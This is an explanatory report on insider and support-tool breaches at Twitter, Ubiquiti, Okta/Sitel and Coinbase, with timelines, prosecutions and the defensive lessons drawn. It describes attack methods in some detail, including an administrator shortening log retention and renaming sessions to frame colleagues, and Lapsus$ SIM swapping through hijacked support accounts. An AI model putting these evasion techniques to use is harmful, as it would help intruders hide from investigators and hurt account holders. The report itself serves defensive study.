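The hackers began with "OG" usernames, very short handles that collectors prize, and were discussing their sale in the small hours. Just before 2pm Eastern time, pictures of Twitter's internal tool appeared on some of the stolen OG accounts. According to BTW Media's timeline, the hackers sent private requests for bitcoin from a cryptocurrency trader's account at 2:16pm and started on cryptocurrency companies at 3:18pm. By then Twitter's incident responders were investigating suspicious calls and logins. Between 4:17pm and 6:05pm, the hackers tweeted from the accounts of politicians, business leaders and entertainers.

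News reports often merged the counts of affected accounts, which measure different things and overlap.

| What the attackers did | Accounts |
|---|---|
| Targeted the account through the support tools | 130 |
| Reset the password, logged in and tweeted | 45 |
| Opened the private-message inbox | Up to 36 |
| Downloaded an archive of the account's data | 7 |

One of the inboxes the attackers accessed belonged to an elected official in the Netherlands. Twitter first said that they had downloaded the archives of up to eight accounts and that none of these was verified, meaning none had the badge Twitter then used to mark the genuine accounts of public figures. The attackers also used the internal tool to request archives for another 52 accounts, but did not download them. An archive can hold a user's messages, contacts and advertising profile, so the seven people whose archives were downloaded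 may have lost more privacy than the celebrities whose accounts sent the scam tweets.

DFS put the bitcoin taken at about $118,000. In a later British judgment, *Director of Public Prosecutions v Joseph James O'Connor & Ors*, Mrs Justice Hill (2025) recorded 426 transfers totalling just over 12.86 bitcoin. The victims may have lost less. The analysis firm Chainalysis thought about $20,000 of the money came from the hackers themselves, presumably to make the scam look busy.

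The theft could easily have been much larger. Four cryptocurrency companies that DFS supervises blocked about $1.35 million in payments to the hackers' addresses, more than eleven times what the hackers received. Coinbase alone stopped about 5,670 transfers. DFS presented the blocking as evidence that its cybersecurity rules work. Comparing the companies with Twitter is slightly unfair to Twitter, because the companies had to block addresses that the hackers had published, whereas Twitter had to recognise a stolen employee login.

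The amount the hackers stole is also a poor measure of what they could have done with their access. In 2013, hijackers of the Associated Press's Twitter account posted a false report of an explosion at the White House, and share prices briefly fell. The 2020 hackers could have tried something similar from dozens of accounts at once.

### Twitter locks out its own staff and users

Twitter publicly acknowledged the incident at 5:45pm. At first it could not tell which employees' sessions were genuine, so it broadly revoked staff access to internal systems. From 6:18pm it also stopped many verified accounts from tweeting or changing their passwords, and locked accounts whose passwords had recently changed. Most accounts could tweet again by 8:41pm.

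These measures stopped the hackers from spreading the scam, but they also kept other people from publishing urgent messages. The US National Weather Service could not send a tornado advisory through its account, and DFS could not use its own. Twitter had also taken away the tools its employees needed to restore users' accounts. Two weeks later, Twitter was still warning users of slow support, slow handling of reported tweets and delays for outside developers, and it had switched off the feature that lets people download their data. According to a summary of Wired's *How Twitter Survived Its Biggest Hack* (2020), operations took about a month to return to something like normal.

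Some of this disruption was unavoidable once Twitter had lost track of who was using its tools. There would have been less of it if a separate system had handled changes to passwords and email addresses, because Twitter could have frozen those changes while its moderators kept working.

### What the regulator found

DFS found that Twitter had been without a chief information security officer since December 2019 and had added no significant controls after March 2020 to offset the risks of remote work. It judged Twitter's access controls and security monitoring inadequate by the standard it applies to financial companies.

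The vacancy is the hardest of these findings to connect to the attack. A security chief might have pushed through hardware keys or cut the number of people with tool access before July, but might also have done neither, and Twitter could have made both changes without one. Remote work has a clearer link, since the hackers based their story on the strained VPN, but the former employees who spoke to CNN knew of no evidence that Twitter had relaxed its rules for people working at home.

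The monitoring failure may matter most. DFS concluded that better monitoring could have caught the activity closer to real time or ended the risky sessions. Former employees told Reuters that Twitter had improved its logging of staff activity, but someone still has to act on the logs during an attack. This activity was also easier to detect than Snowden's copying at the NSA, which resembled his job, because few support workers have a reason to change the login details of several cryptocurrency companies in one afternoon.

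DFS wanted a new council to designate the largest social media companies as "systemically important", as the United States does with large banks, and an expert agency to supervise them. Sullivan & Cromwell's *New York DFS Calls for Regulation of Social Media Platforms* (2020) judged that the plan would need legislation.

Twitter said it had cooperated with the review and was strengthening security for its teams and its platform (NDTV, 2020). Jack Dorsey, then its chief executive, had already told investors in July that the company "fell behind" on protecting employees from deception and on restricting its internal tools. Twitter cut the number of people with tool access even though this slowed their work, sped up the rollout of phishing-resistant security keys, expanded training and hired a security chief. These remedies fit the attack well, because the keys counter the relay and fewer people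 have access to the tools. BTW Media found no independently audited report on whether Twitter had completed them.

### Staff access before and after the hack

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had raised the same weakness a decade earlier, after intruders obtained administrative control of Twitter in 2009, reset users' passwords and sent tweets from their accounts. It alleged that Twitter had failed to restrict administrative access to the people whose jobs required it. Twitter did not admit breaking the law, but a 2011 FTC order required it to run a written security programme covering account takeovers and unauthorised administrative control, and to undergo regular independent assessments.

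The FTC acted again in 2022, when Twitter agreed to pay a $150 million penalty over its use of phone numbers and email addresses to target ads. Twitter had collected them for security between 2014 and 2019. The case did not resolve whether the 2020 hack had breached the earlier order, and BTW Media found no FTC ruling on this.

Twitter employees had also abused their access. A jury convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former employee, of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia. He received a 42-month sentence and had to forfeit $242,000, the value of a watch and cash he had taken as bribes. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors must try him in Washington state, where he had sent false documents to federal agents, and not in California, Law360's *Justices Reject Feds' Venue Theory In Twitter Spying Case* reported. The ruling did not address how Twitter should have controlled his access.

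Two whistleblowers later alleged that far more people could reach users' accounts than access to the support tools suggested. Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, who testified to a Senate committee in September 2022, alleged that every engineer, about half of a staff of some 7,000, had access to the live systems that run the service, according to KTVZ's *Twitter is unable to catch and remove foreign agents in its ranks*. *Twitter Whistleblower* (2022), from the Office of Senator Josh Hawley, puts Zatko's figure for engineers with access to user data at more than 4,000 and quotes him as saying that engineers could "tweet as anybody".

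The second whistleblower filed a complaint the following month about an internal function nicknamed "GodMode". As many as 4,000 employees could use it to post or delete tweets on other people's accounts, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Whistleblower expresses concerns about privacy and data at Twitter in October complaint*. The complaint also alleged that Twitter could not log who used it. The Washington Examiner's *Twitter allowed all staff access to personal user accounts, whistleblower says* (2023) quotes a further allegation that Twitter had publicly declared the problems of 2020 fixed.

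These are allegations, and the second person's figure may not be independent of Zatko's, which had been public for a month. They describe a different route from the one the hackers took. Twitter could have cut its support staff's access as it promised and still have left thousands of engineers able to do the same things through the underlying systems. A company that counts only the users of its support console would miss those engineers, much as the NSA could not get a reliable count of privileged users from its spreadsheet.

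### The prosecutions

About two weeks after the hack, police arrested Graham Ivan Clark, a 17-year-old from Tampa whom Florida prosecutors called the mastermind. WUSF (2021) reported that he pleaded guilty in March 2021 and received three years in a juvenile facility followed by three years' probation, the maximum under the state's youthful-offender law. Federal prosecutors charged two others, aged 19 and 22, with aiding the hack.

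Joseph James O'Connor, a British citizen extradited from Spain, pleaded guilty in New York in May 2023 and was sentenced to five years in prison the next month. He was mainly a customer in the Twitter conspiracy. He discussed buying access to several accounts and agreed to pay $10,000 for one. His sentence was not for the Twitter hack alone, since it also covered the theft of about $794,000 in cryptocurrency from another company, the takeover of TikTok and Snapchat accounts, and stalking. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.K. Citizen Sentenced To Five Years In Prison For Cybercrime Offenses* dates his associates' first access to the tools to early July, somewhat before the calls that DFS describes. That may only be loose wording, but it leaves some doubt about when the intrusion began.

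In November 2025, after O'Connor had served his sentence, the High Court in London ordered the recovery of cryptocurrency worth about £4.1 million from accounts he controlled. The judgment does not support the connection between the money and the hack suggested by headlines such as *UK orders Twitter hacker to repay $5.4 million in Bitcoin* (2025). Investigators traced the funds to transfers in February and March 2020, before the hack, and in late July, but never found their original source. British law did not require the judge, Hill, to identify the crime that produced the money. She inferred that the funds were criminal proceeds because O'Connor had used other people's accounts, had tried to hide where the money came from and had no lawful income that could explain it.

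## Nickolas Sharp at Ubiquiti, December 2020: a cloud administrator steals data and poses as the attacker

Five months after the Twitter hack, the engineer Nickolas Sharp copied gigabytes of confidential data from his employer, Ubiquiti, a New York company that makes wireless networking equipment. He then demanded a ransom while posing as an outside hacker. Sharp administered the company's cloud systems, so he did not have to deceive anyone to get in, and he could change the logs that recorded what he did there. Ubiquiti put him on the team it formed to investigate the theft.

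Sharp pleaded guilty in February 2023, so the outline of the case is not in doubt. Court papers call his employer only "Company-1", but TechTarget's *Former Ubiquiti engineer arrested for inside threat attack* identified it as Ubiquiti from the details of the breach and Sharp's LinkedIn page. The most exact times come from the indictment, which SecureWorld (2021) quotes at length, but they were never tested at trial. The podcast Darknet Diaries adds details and lists a sentencing filing among its sources, but it also dramatises Sharp's thoughts and gives inconsistent values for the bitcoin he demanded, so details found only there are less certain.

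### A key and a shared account

Ubiquiti hired Sharp in August 2018 and eventually paid him close to $250,000 a year. He wrote software and was responsible for securing the company's cloud infrastructure, according to The Record's *Feds get guilty plea in Ubiquiti data extortion case*. He administered Ubiquiti's account with Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out servers and storage. He also had the highest level of rights on its account with GitHub, a service where companies keep their source code, and could access all or nearly all of the code there.

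By December 2020 Sharp was interviewing for a job elsewhere. At 2:55am on 10 December, and again at 3:16am, he used his own company login to open a key stored in AWS. The key worked much like a password and let its holder obtain other credentials and search the infrastructure. About two minutes later he used it to connect to AWS through Surfshark, a commercial VPN. Unlike Twitter's VPN, a commercial VPN is meant to hide where its customers are. It passes their traffic through its own servers, so the sites they visit record the VPN's IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection) instead of theirs. Sharp then ran a command that returns the name of the account in use, which confirmed that the key worked.

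An investigator who looked only at this last connection would have thought an outsider was using a stolen key. AWS accepts such a key from anyone who holds it, just as a website accepts a session token. To suspect Sharp, the investigator would also have needed the record of him opening the key two minutes earlier.

Sharp did much the same at GitHub. At 9:58pm on 21 December he logged in and, according to the timeline in Zoho's *Email breach chronicles*, looked at the names of certain repositories, the folders that hold a project's code and its past versions. A minute later he connected through Surfshark with a high-level company account and began cloning repositories (copying them whole) to his own computer. Darknet Diaries describes the account as shared, in which case its name did not identify the employee using it.

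Then Sharp's home internet failed, and the copying stopped at about 2:16am. Service resumed at about 2:54am, and roughly a minute later he was using the company account to send clone commands from his home IP address in Portland, Oregon, with no VPN to mask it. The VPN was soon working again, and he cloned about 155 repositories between 3:04am and 5:31am. According to the podcast Darknet Diaries, he had switched on a feature that should have blocked all traffic whenever the VPN dropped. The podcast's explanations for why that feature failed are only guesses.

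Ubiquiti's staff discovered the breach on 28 December, according to Zoho, six days after the cloning. Cloning 155 repositories in two and a half hours through a consumer VPN is much rarer than a developer copying one or two late at night, so an alert for it would have produced few false alarms. Sharp might have received the alert himself, though, because cloud security was part of his job.

*Whodunnit?*, a commentary on the case by the security company Sophos, includes two-person approval for important system operations among its lessons. Approval would have been most useful for the key that led to other credentials. Few people need to open such a key, so requiring a second approver would slow little work, and that person might have asked why Sharp wanted it at three in the morning. Developers clone repositories every day, so limiting how many one account can copy in an hour would be more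 practical for cloning than requiring approval.

### Logs set to delete themselves

The AWS service CloudTrail records requests to a customer's account, including the credential used, the time and the IP address. It saves these records as files in a storage folder, or bucket, that belongs to the customer. To limit storage costs, customers often attach a lifecycle rule to a bucket, which tells AWS to delete files once they reach a certain age. Sharp set a one-day lifecycle rule on the bucket that held Ubiquiti's CloudTrail logs, according to Wiz's *Ubiquiti incident*.

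After that, AWS would automatically delete every log file more than a day old, whoever's activity it recorded. Sharp did not have to find and delete the incriminating entries one by one, which would have left suspicious gaps in an otherwise full log. CloudTrail would normally record the change to the rule as well, but that entry would go into the same bucket and be deleted a day later. A team that began collecting logs on 28 December could therefore have found nothing in the bucket from the nights of the theft. The indictment says only that Sharp changed the retention of "certain logs", so it is unclear how much evidence Ubiquiti lost.

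Sharp also changed session file names to make it look as though his co-workers were responsible, according to *Former Employee Of Technology Company Sentenced To Six Years In Prison*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York. A session is one continuous period of use, and its name helps an investigator group the commands from that period and trace them to a person. Darknet Diaries reports that he renamed 18 sessions and that the new names pointed to colleagues who ran the company's software systems.

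If an administrator can edit a session name, the name is weak evidence of who used the session. An investigator could expose the change by comparing the name with the credential and IP address in an unaltered copy of the log, if one existed. Without such a copy, false names can do more harm than missing entries, because they may lead investigators to suspect an innocent colleague.

Prosecutors treated the tampering as important in its own right. The first count against Sharp was intentionally damaging a protected computer. *Former Employee Of Technology Company Charged With Stealing Confidential Data*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, describes the damage as his changes to log retention policies and other files.

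### Why somebody else should hold the logs

An administrator can often delete or rewrite log entries, or turn off logging, with the same permissions needed for ordinary maintenance. Sharp could change Ubiquiti's logging, whereas Snowden had to get around the NSA's.

The usual remedy is to copy each log entry immediately to a separate system run by other people. That system should be append-only, meaning that it accepts new entries but nobody can alter or delete old ones before a fixed date. If Ubiquiti had sent complete cloud logs to such a system, it would have kept the entries showing that the key was opened with Sharp's login at 3:16am and used from a Surfshark address two minutes later. It would also have kept the sessions' original names, the order that cut retention to one day, and a record of which credential was used to give that order. Sharp might still have stopped AWS from sending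 new entries, but the order to stop would normally have been among the last to arrive, and monitoring software can raise an alarm when a busy log stops receiving entries.

The separate log would have helped investigators clear the colleagues Sharp tried to implicate and focus on the people who had opened the key. It would not have prevented the theft or proved by itself that Sharp was behind the VPN. The safeguard works only if no cloud administrator also holds the top account on the log system, because that person could delete both copies.

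Much of the known evidence against Sharp came from records outside Ubiquiti's cloud. GitHub's logs showed the connection from his home address, according to the podcast Darknet Diaries, and the gap in the copying matched the internet outage at his house. Payment records showed that he had bought a 27-month Surfshark subscription through his own PayPal account in July 2020. According to the podcast, examiners also found from his home router that a MacBook he had not handed over had transferred about as much data as was stolen. Because investigators caught Sharp quickly, Sophos assumes that Ubiquiti must also have kept at least some logs he could not alter, which may be right.

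The home IP address gave investigators a name to look for. Surfshark has many customers, so the PayPal record became informative only after that. Without the outage that exposed the address, investigators would have had to work from records such as who had opened the key, which were the kind Sharp was trying to delete.

### The thief on the investigating team

Sharp was a natural choice to help investigate and repair the breach, because a cloud administrator knows the systems and can revoke stolen credentials. But the role gave him a chance to learn what his colleagues suspected and to mislead them. According to Darknet Diaries, when some of them began looking into the use of Surfshark, he told them he had never used it.

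The ransom note arrived in January 2021, at 4:01am, by email and through Keybase, an encrypted messaging service on which Sharp contacted a senior member of the cybersecurity team. He demanded 50 bitcoin, then worth about $1.9 million, and offered in exchange to return the data and reveal a "backdoor", a hidden way into Ubiquiti's systems. Prosecutors call the backdoor "purported", but a response team still has to take such a claim seriously, and searching for an outsider's way in leaves less time to investigate people who already had access.

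Ubiquiti refused to pay. Three minutes before the deadline, Sharp sent another Keybase message, "No BTC. No talk. We done here.", with a link to a public folder containing some of the stolen files. Darknet Diaries reports that Keybase removed the files after Ubiquiti contacted it.

Until it knows more, a company can guard against this by keeping the evidence away from anyone whose credentials could have produced the activity. In a small cloud team, that may exclude everyone who understands the systems. Those people can still answer questions and carry out repairs, while outside investigators or staff from another department hold the logs and the list of suspects. According to the podcast, Ubiquiti brought in a forensics team and had Sharp hand over his work computer and router.

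### A false whistleblower

FBI agents searched Sharp's home on 24 March 2021 and seized several devices, including the laptop he had used for the theft, which he had wiped and reset. He told them that he was not the attacker and had not used Surfshark before the company discovered the breach. When they showed him the record of his Surfshark purchase, he said that someone else must have used his PayPal account.

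A few days later he contacted Brian Krebs, a journalist who covers cybercrime, presenting himself as an anonymous whistleblower who had worked on Ubiquiti's response. He claimed that an unknown hacker had gained root access to the company's AWS accounts and that Ubiquiti was playing down the damage. Krebs published the story on 30 March. Sharp also tried to get regulators in the United States and abroad to investigate.

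AppleInsider's *Ubiquiti massive data breach 'catastrophically worse' than reported, says whistleblower* quotes Sharp accusing the company of "negligent logging" that left it "unable to prove or disprove what they accessed". Sharp had tried to destroy some of the evidence himself, but his accusation could still have been partly true because it concerned database access records, which are different from the CloudTrail logs. He also alleged that Ubiquiti's lawyers had overruled repeated requests to make all customers change their credentials.

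Ubiquiti had told customers on 11 January about unauthorised access to its IT systems. After Krebs's article, it said its analysis had not changed and that the attacker had neither compromised nor targeted customer data. According to TechTarget, it added that it had strong evidence pointing to "an individual with intricate knowledge of our cloud infrastructure", but could not comment further while cooperating with law enforcement. So Ubiquiti could not publicly name Sharp as a suspect while he was attacking it in the press.

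Ubiquiti's shares fell by about 20% between 30 and 31 March, cutting its market value by more than $4 billion. In *Former Employee Of Technology Company Pleads Guilty To Stealing Confidential Data*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York says in the heading that the articles resulted in the loss, but says in the text only that the loss "followed" them. Neither statement is based on a published estimate of how the shares would have performed without the articles. Investors may have reacted to Sharp's false claims, to the real theft or to both.

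### The "unsanctioned security drill"

The authorities arrested Sharp on 1 December 2021 and charged him with four crimes. He pleaded guilty to three: damaging a protected computer, wire fraud and making false statements to the FBI. Lee (2023), in *For Stealing Files From Ubiquiti Nickolas Sharp Got SDNY Plea Deal*, reports that the plea deal dropped the fourth count, which concerned the extortion threat, and set the sentencing guideline range at 97 to 121 months.

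Sharp asked the judge for no prison time. He said he had carried out an "unsanctioned security drill" that left Ubiquiti safer, according to TechSpot. He blamed the chief executive, Robert Pera, for preventing him from "resolving outstanding security issues", and said this had led him to an "idiotic hyperfixation" on fixing them.

Some of the weaknesses were real. One key led to other credentials, and one GitHub account could reach nearly all the code. But Ubiquiti was paying Sharp to look after its cloud security, and if this had been a drill, he would have had no reason to implicate colleagues or lie to the FBI. He had also admitted planning his actions for financial gain. Darknet Diaries reports that, soon after copying the data, he asked a colleague whether employees could collect money from the company's reward scheme for reporting security flaws. The colleague found the question suspicious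 and saved the message.

Bloomberg Law's *Engineer Gets 6 Years After Saying His Theft Made Ubiquiti Safer* (2023) reported that Judge Katherine Polk Failla rejected Sharp's claim that the plan had begun as a drill. "It was not up to Mr. Sharp to play God in this circumstance," she told the court. On 10 May 2023 she sentenced him to six years in prison, about two years below the bottom of the guideline range, followed by three years of supervised release. She also ordered him to pay $1,590,487 in restitution. That is close to the more than $1.5 million that TechSpot says Ubiquiti spent dealing with the theft, but a tiny fraction of the fall in the company's market value.

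### The lawsuit against Krebs

Ubiquiti sued Krebs for defamation in a federal court in Virginia on 29 March 2022, according to Law360's *UBIQUITI INC. v. KREBS et al* (2022). Sharp had been arrested almost four months earlier. The company sought $425,000 in damages and alleged that Krebs had falsely accused it of covering up the attack, according to SC Media's *Ubiquiti seeks $425K in damages against industry blogger Brian Krebs*. Last Week in AWS's *Ubiquiti teaches AWS security and crisis comms via counterexample*, a commentary by a Ubiquiti customer, said the complaint was so poorly drafted that it was hard to tell exactly what the company was accusing Krebs of.

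On 31 August 2022 Krebs apologised to Ubiquiti in a statement on his website, Krebs on Security (2022). He wrote that his only source was the man prosecutors had since indicted, that he no longer trusted this source, and that he was removing the articles. He did not mention the lawsuit or a settlement. Checking the source's credentials would not have exposed him, because Sharp did work at Ubiquiti and had been on the team that responded to the breach.

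## Okta and Lapsus$, January 2022: a contractor's support workstation

In January 2022 Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers that included teenagers, took over a computer that a contractor's employee used to handle support requests for the identity provider Okta. They controlled it for 25 minutes, looked at two customers' accounts and, according to Okta, changed nothing. Okta told its customers two months later, after the hackers posted screenshots.

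Nickolas Sharp's rights at Ubiquiti covered one company, but Okta's support staff work across many. Each Okta customer has a tenant, a separate area of the service that holds its list of users and its login rules. The customer's own administrators run the tenant, but when something breaks they ask Okta for help, and a support engineer has to look inside. Whoever controls that engineer's computer can reach companies whose own security has not failed. In five days that January, staff at the contractor in this case opened the tenants of 366 customers.

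### Five days inside Sitel

The engineer worked for Sykes, an outsourcing company that Sitel, a large customer-service firm, had bought in September 2021. *Lapsus$ found a spreadsheet of passwords as they breached Okta, documents show* (Dissent, 2022) relays a TechCrunch report that the hackers entered Sitel's network with stolen credentials. Much of what is known about their next steps comes from two leaked pages of a timeline by Sitel's forensic investigators. The security researcher Bill Demirkapi posted the pages in late March and identified the investigators as the firm Mandiant. Okta told VentureBeat that the pages appeared to be part of the report on the incident, and did not dispute that they were authentic.

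The first remote desktop connection through the engineer's account in the timeline was on 19 January. Remote desktop is a Windows feature that lets someone operate a computer from elsewhere. According to IT Pro's *Leaked report on Okta breach reveals finer details of LAPSUS$ operation*, the hackers disabled the security software, downloaded a well-known tool called Mimikatz from its public GitHub page and used it to collect credentials that gave them wider rights in Sitel's network. Finally, they set rules that forwarded all of Sitel's incoming and outgoing email. Anyone receiving that mail could have followed Sitel's response to the breach, as Sharp had followed Ubiquiti's from inside the investigating team.

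Okta gives a slightly earlier start date, based on the forensic firm's conclusion that the hackers had access to Sitel from 16 to 21 January. Both dates may be right, since the hackers could have been elsewhere in the network before they used the engineer's account.

The contents of one file remain in dispute. Early on 21 January the hackers opened a spreadsheet named "DomAdmins-LastPass.xlsx", according to Slashdot's *Lapsus$ Found a Spreadsheet of Passwords as They Breached Okta, Documents Show*. LastPass is a password manager, and a domain administrator controls the Windows computers across a network, so the name suggests that someone had exported the passwords for Sitel's most powerful accounts into an ordinary file. BleepingComputer's *Sitel on Okta breach* reports that Sitel denied the file contained any passwords. The leaked pages give the file's name but do not establish what was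 in it.

### A failed login and an open session

At 23:18 UTC on 20 January, Okta's security team received an alert that someone in a new location had added a password as a login factor to the Sitel engineer's Okta account. The engineer did not accept the MFA prompt, so the intruder could not log in. Okta treated the alert as a security incident within half an hour. At 00:28, seventy minutes after the alert, it ended the engineer's sessions and suspended the account (Okta, 2022).

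MFA therefore blocked the login, though a similar prompt had failed to block one at Twitter. But the hackers controlled a computer that was already logged in to Okta's support tools. David Bradbury, Okta's chief security officer, compared this to a stranger sitting down at a laptop that its owner had left open in a coffee shop. Binding the session token to the device would not have helped, because the hackers were using that device.

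Okta says the hackers controlled the workstation for 25 minutes on 21 January but does not give the hour, so it is unclear whether the suspension at 00:28 ended their access or whether they had already stopped.

### What SuperUser could and could not do

Support engineers did most of their work in SuperUser, an application Okta had built for basic management of customers' tenants. The name alarmed people who saw it in the screenshots, and Okta had to explain that a SuperUser login did not give the rights of a "superadmin". According to Okta's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding the January 2022 Compromise* (2022), an engineer could see lists of a customer's users and trigger password or MFA resets, but could not read or choose the new password, create or delete users, or download a customer's database. Engineers could also act inside a tenant through a function called impersonation, but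 only after the customer's administrator had granted access.

These limits made SuperUser much less dangerous than Twitter's support tools, which were enough on their own to take over an account. Under least privilege, support staff could trigger a password reset, but according to Okta, an attacker who did so would also have needed control of the user's email account to take over the account.

The protection was weaker against Lapsus$ than against many other attackers, because the group also bought stolen passwords and hijacked phone numbers. An MFA reset might have removed the last obstacle for someone who already had an employee's password. Callers like the Twitter hackers could also have used a list of users to choose whom to phone next. Okta later restricted what support engineers could view, which suggests some had been able to see more than their work required.

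### From 366 customers to two

Okta published two very different figures for the number of customers affected.

| | Worst case, March 2022 | Final finding, April 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Period examined | Five days, 16 to 21 January | 25 minutes on 21 January |
| Whose activity | Every Sitel employee who used SuperUser | The hackers, on one workstation |
| Main evidence | More than 125,000 log entries | A forensic report that Okta commissioned |
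| Customers | 366, about 2.5% of the total | 2 |

The first figure was high because Okta counted every tenant that any Sitel employee had opened, including those opened for legitimate support work. Okta had little choice, because the hackers were working through a real engineer's session and their actions would have looked like the engineer's own. As late as 25 March, Okta reported that it had found no suspicious activity in its systems apart from the blocked login, although the hackers had already looked into two tenants.

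Okta hired a forensic firm, which it did not name, to examine Sitel's workstation and separate the hackers' actions from the engineer's. In April, Okta announced that besides the two tenants, the hackers had seen some information in the workplace programs Slack and Jira. Okta said they had been "unable to successfully perform" any password or MFA resets, configuration changes or impersonation. That wording leaves open whether they tried. Okta published only a summary and gave the full report to the customers it had originally listed as possibly affected, so outsiders cannot check how the firm reached its conclusions.

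The smaller number is the better estimate of what the hackers did, while the larger one indicates how much a patient intruder could have reached through the same contractor. Least privilege kept the hackers from doing much inside each tenant, but it doesn't explain why they opened only two. The more likely reason is that they controlled the machine only briefly.

### Two months before customers knew

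On 21 January, Okta sent Sitel the technical traces of the attempted login, then waited for Sitel's investigation. Sitel's investigators worked until 28 February and dated their report 10 March. On 17 March, Okta received a summary that did not include the screenshots Lapsus$ would later post. Lapsus$ posted them at 03:30 UTC on 22 March, and Okta connected them to the January incident within 90 minutes. Okta received the complete report about nine hours after the screenshots appeared.

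*Official Okta Statement on LAPSUS$ Claims* (Bradbury, 2022), Okta's first public response that day, stated that the service "has not been breached" and described an "unsuccessful attempt" to compromise a support engineer's account. Both statements were narrowly accurate, because the login had failed and nobody had broken into Okta's own servers. But a customer could easily have concluded that no outsider had seen any customer's data. About a day later, Okta said that as many as 366 customers could have been affected.

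Forbes reported "fury" that Okta had not told customers for months. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts that examined major cyber incidents, cited the article in its *Review of the Attacks Associated with LAPSUS$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023). On 25 March Okta admitted that "we made an error". It accepted responsibility for its supplier and said that in January it had known only of a blocked account takeover, but should have pressed Sitel harder for information. Bradbury also regretted not acting faster on the 17 March summary, although he was "greatly disappointed" by how long Sitel's report had taken.

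In January, Okta knew that someone had tried to take over the account of a person with access to customers' tenants, and that Sitel had called in forensic investigators. It did not yet know that the hackers had opened two tenants, so it could not have told customers about that. But it could have reviewed SuperUser activity then, as it later did in about a day. An early warning would also have let customers search their own logs for unexpected resets. According to the final report, they would have found none from this intrusion, but nobody could have assured them of that in January.

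Okta stopped working with Sitel on 26 March. It promised to manage every outside device that connects to its support tools, so that it could investigate without waiting for a supplier. It also said that customers would be able to see more clearly in their own logs when support staff used SuperUser. Managing the devices best addresses what went wrong, because Okta's two-month delay was largely due to waiting for evidence from a computer it did not control. Managing devices would not have prevented the breach of Okta's support system in autumn 2023, which was of a different kind.

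### How Lapsus$ worked

The Board counted eight to ten known members of Lapsus$ in April 2022, mainly in Britain and Brazil. The group announced its attacks on Telegram, where it had tens of thousands of followers and polled them on whom to attack next. It attacked dozens of companies and government agencies, and Uber attributed its September 2022 breach to a hacker affiliated with Lapsus$. Money was one motive, though some members seemed to want attention or amusement. The FBI told the Board that it had found no evidence that anyone paid a ransom, but other experts believed some victims had.

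One of the group's main techniques was SIM swapping, in which an attacker gets a phone company to move a victim's number to a SIM card the attacker controls. Lapsus$ first gathered the victim's details, sometimes by posing as police and sending a company a false emergency request for data. It then used a phone company employee's hijacked account to move the number in the customer-management tool. The victim's calls and texts then went to Lapsus$, including login codes and password-reset links. A SIM swap done this way is another abuse of a support console, and it undermines MFA for every service that sends codes to that number. Lapsus$ tried to use one phone company's tools against accounts linked to the FBI and the Department of Defense, but extra protections on those accounts stopped the attempt.

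The group also tried to buy access. It offered phone company employees up to $20,000 a week to perform SIM swaps, and the Board heard that shop staff had accepted as little as $500 to $1,000 from such criminals. Other recruits handed over their passwords or approved MFA prompts for the attackers.

A third technique was to phone a company's help desk, pretend to be an employee and ask for a password reset. The callers had researched the answers to security questions beforehand. In the Twitter attack, the callers had instead posed as IT staff and phoned employees. Training employees to distrust such calls does not protect a help desk from a caller who claims to be locked out.

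The Board did not see these groups use previously unknown software flaws. Organisations that used hardware keys, noticed unusual account activity quickly and had rehearsed their response did best. The evidence is incomplete because the Board could not compel anyone to testify. Of the twelve victims it approached, six took part, four declined and two did not reply. The six that took part may have been better prepared than the rest.

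### What the Board recommended

The Board recommended that organisations stop sending login codes by text message or voice call and move to phishing-resistant MFA, eventually without passwords. It also recommended a fresh phishing-resistant check for each sensitive action, such as opening a confidential customer record or performing a SIM swap. That check would have been useful at Sitel, where the session was already open. A hacker working by remote desktop cannot touch a hardware key on the engineer's desk, although a distracted engineer might touch it by mistake.

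It proposed that phone companies let customers lock their accounts against SIM swaps, and delay a swap by up to 24 hours when the person requesting it could not prove their identity. It also recommended that regulators require reports of fraudulent swaps and penalise companies with lax controls.

The Board's advice on outsourcing is the most relevant to Okta. Some companies had left their outsourcing firms out of their security planning altogether, and most contracts did not clearly state who was responsible for what during an attack. The Board wanted contracts to hold contractors to the client's security standards, and it wanted both sides to rehearse a joint response. For highly sensitive work, it suggested that contractors' staff use computers owned by the client, though this costs more and so partly defeats the purpose of outsourcing.

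The Board was not a regulator, so companies were free to ignore its recommendations. Phone companies, however, became subject to rules against SIM-swap fraud that the Federal Communications Commission adopted in November 2023. Protection for session tokens has advanced more slowly. The Board pointed to two proposals for binding tokens to a device, but NIST still called the technology emerging two years later. The Board had also hoped that Congress would give it a limited power to demand evidence, but the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members in January 2025, along with those of the department's other advisory committees. Later breaches suggest that the weaknesses the Board described in outsourcing and in defenses against bribery are still common.

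### Bribed support agents at Coinbase

In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase disclosed that criminals had paid several support workers outside the United States to copy customers' data. The workers took it from internal systems they were allowed to use for their jobs, according to the company's filing with the US financial regulator, reproduced on thrunt.pages.dev. The criminals then demanded $20 million. Coinbase refused and offered a $20 million reward for information leading to the criminals' arrest and conviction, Fortune (2025) reported.

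The data covered more than 69,000 customers. Criminals used it to pose as Coinbase employees and persuade some customers to transfer their cryptocurrency. Coinbase promised to reimburse its customers and estimated the total cost at $180 million to $400 million, according to Fortune (2025), or roughly $2,600 to $5,800 for each customer in the data.

These agents did not need to reset a password or change an account, because the information they could read was valuable enough. Okta had defended SuperUser largely by pointing to what engineers could not do to an account, but limits of that kind would have done little to protect Coinbase's customers. The ticket rule that Barrett and colleagues describe would have been more relevant, as would a daily limit on how many records each agent can view. An agent could still copy the records of customers who really had asked for help, but collecting tens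 of thousands would take much longer.

Some of the agents worked in India for TaskUs, an American outsourcing company. teiss' *Bribery scheme at Indian call center linked to $400 million Coinbase data* puts typical pay for such work at $500 to $700 a month, so a bribe of $10,000 would exceed a year's wages. Higher pay would make bribery more expensive but would not rule it out, as Sharp's salary of nearly $250,000 shows.

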